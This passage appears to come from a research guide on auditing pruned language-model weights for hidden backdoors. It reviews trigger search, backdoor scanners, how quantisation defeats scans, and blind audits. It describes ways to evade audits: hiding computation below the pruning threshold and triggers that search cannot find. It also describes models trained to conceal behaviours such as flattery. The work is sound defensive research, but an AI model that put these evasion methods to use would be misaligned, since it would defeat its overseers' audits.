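Differential testing gives the same input to two versions of a program and looks for differences in their behaviour. A search can find such differences much faster than random sampling. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, tested 21 pairs of original and compressed networks, including pruned ones. Their method repeatedly alters an image, favouring changes that make the two networks' outputs differ more or produce outputs not seen before. They counted disagreements on the standard datasets for three of the pairs and found them on at most 0.62% of images. But the search found a disagreement from every starting image in all 21 pairs, after an average of 25 queries and about half a second.

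Language models are harder to search because text changes in whole tokens. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the same model in two 16-bit number formats and looked for prompts that it refused in one format and answered harmfully in the other. For one 7-billion-parameter model, random search succeeded in 2% of 50 tests, a common random-mutation method in 8%, and a search guided by both versions of the model in 72%. Each round of the guided search took about 10 seconds on two GPUs, and successful searches averaged 45 rounds, or about 15 GPU-minutes. At that rate, 200 searches on the reduced model and 200 on a control would take about 100 GPU-hours.

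The search needs a control because these two versions differed only in rounding. If such a small change can make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, a strong enough search will probably find a serious difference after almost any change to the weights. Such a difference would refute a claim about every possible prompt, but it wouldn't show that the discarded weights contain a hidden behaviour. The researcher should therefore run the same search with one of the shuffled sets from step 3 and check whether it finds differences more easily for the discarded set.

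Large differences can also be trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that the largest disagreements between two models on ordinary prompts were mainly stylistic, such as whether a list of options used headings or bold text. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) describes a method for identifying the kinds of prompt on which two models disagree, which could help a researcher sort through many differences.

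Guided search also requires partly correct triggers to have some measurable effect. If the planted trigger has no effect until all three tokens are present, two correct tokens score no better than none. Trying every sequence instead would take about 10 billion GPU-hours at the rate in the example.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that part of a trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest models they tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. If that were true of the example model, the researcher could search for such a token by trying all 50,000, which would take about 4 GPU-hours.

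Bullwinkel and colleagues also avoided searching the whole vocabulary. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and prompting can make them repeat those examples. The scanner collects repeated fragments and tests which ones cause unusual attention patterns and changes in the output. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 with one that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The method works mainly for fixed triggers, and it might fail if an attacker planted the backdoor by editing weights directly, since the model might have no examples to memorise.

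Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028, are a separate problem. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded in toy cases but failed in more realistic ones.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for prompts close to the trigger instead. They train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then see where the two still differ. One planted backdoor made a model quote Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the ten most suspicious groups of prompts, the method scored 0.74 for this backdoor, against about 0.01 for a random order. It scored 0.34 for a backdoor with a fixed text trigger. The test prompts included a few groups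 chosen to be close to the triggers, so a real search might do worse.

A researcher could adapt this idea by training the reduced model's surviving weights to match the full model on ordinary prompts, while holding the discarded weights at zero. Prompts on which the two models still differed strongly would be worth examining. However, this check could also miss the three-token trigger in the example, because an arbitrary trigger might have no related prompts.

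### Step 7: change the rule for choosing weights

An attacker who knows that researchers will discard the smallest 20% of the weights can hide computation among them, for instance by rescaling a unit so that its important weights fall below the threshold. Researchers should therefore record the exact model file before choosing, partly at random, how to select the weights to discard.

In the example, the researcher gets 12 rules by combining three scores (magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT) with four cut-offs (10%, 15%, 20% and 25%). A sudden change between two neighbouring cut-offs would be suspicious. Agreement between the three scores is weaker evidence than it looks because they overlap so much. At least one further rule should use a score that rescaling doesn't affect, or balance the paired matrices before measuring magnitude.

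The calibration text should vary too. Singh compared two quantisation methods in eight settings and found that in five of them, a different random sample of calibration text changed which method appeared better.

If a quarter of all possible rules would expose the tampering, 12 rules drawn independently at random would all fail to expose it about 3% of the time. This estimate applies only if the tampering affects the prompts in the test. With the three-token trigger, every rule could pass.

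### Test the version that people run

Researchers should run these comparisons on the version of the model that people will use. If that version is an 8-bit copy, they should choose the discarded weights from that copy and repeat the tests on it.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, showed that a backdoor scan can fail after quantisation even though the backdoor still works. They planted backdoors in two image classifiers, one for everyday objects and one for traffic signs, so that a small white square made the network choose a particular class. Of the five detection methods they tried, only Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors at full precision. After 8-bit quantisation it detected neither, although the white square still worked more than 99% of the time.

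For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes any image fall into that class. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. In the full-precision object classifier, the change for the target class measured 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. In the 8-bit version, the change measured 27.9 for every class, so no class stood out.

Pandey and Ye attribute this to how Neural Cleanse searches. It relies on measuring how small changes to an image affect the output, and quantised weights give it little useful information about that. The identical values support this explanation, as does the classifier's accuracy, which stayed at 90.8%. Quantisation apparently stopped the scan from working but did not otherwise hide the backdoor.

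At 4 bits, the scan still worked for traffic signs but failed for objects, where accuracy had fallen to 52.7%. The study doesn't show that quantisation generally stops backdoor scans from working, because it used one kind of attack on small image classifiers and the other four methods had already failed at full precision.

Pandey and Ye recommend scanning before quantisation and validating defences on the exact version that people will use. Both are necessary because a scan of the full-precision model may work better but can miss an attack that becomes active only after rounding. A scan that finds nothing in the quantised model is informative only if it can find a known backdoor in the same version.

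### Step 8: plant behaviours and run a blind audit

The last step tests the procedure itself. Someone plants known behaviours in some copies of the model, and an auditor who doesn't know which copies contain them runs the other steps.

Blind audits of language models still often miss hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, writing 25,000 tokens per run before making ten guesses. With only an ordinary chat interface, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Testing each set of tools took 896 runs and about 22 million tokens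 from the agent.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all after stronger training against confessing. A detection rate therefore applies only to behaviours planted in similar ways. None of these models was designed to hide a behaviour in small weights, so we can't infer from these rates how well an audit of discarded weights would do.

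The planted behaviours also need checking, because failing to find a behaviour that the model hardly has tells us little about the audit. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models and required each to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed.

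Some copies should be clean, so that the researcher can measure false alarms. All the AuditBench models had a hidden behaviour, and the agent was not penalised for wrong guesses. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor could answer that a model had no hidden behaviour. But its instructions also told it to commit to the most likely behaviour even on weak evidence, which could increase false alarms.

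Suppose the researcher in the example prepares 60 copies: 20 are clean, 20 contain a correction like the one in the pruning attack, eight have a behaviour that depends on the topic, and 12 have a random three-token trigger. Running steps 2 to 7 on every copy takes about 11,000 GPU-hours, excluding training.

Suppose the auditor then flags 28 of the 40 altered copies and none of the clean ones. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%, and the false-alarm rate is below about 14%. But the auditor flagged every copy with a correction or topic-dependent behaviour and missed every copy with a three-token trigger. The researcher can say that the download probably doesn't contain either of the first two kinds of behaviour in the discarded weights. The download does contain a three-token trigger, and the audit has shown that passing the other seven steps is almost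 no evidence against one.
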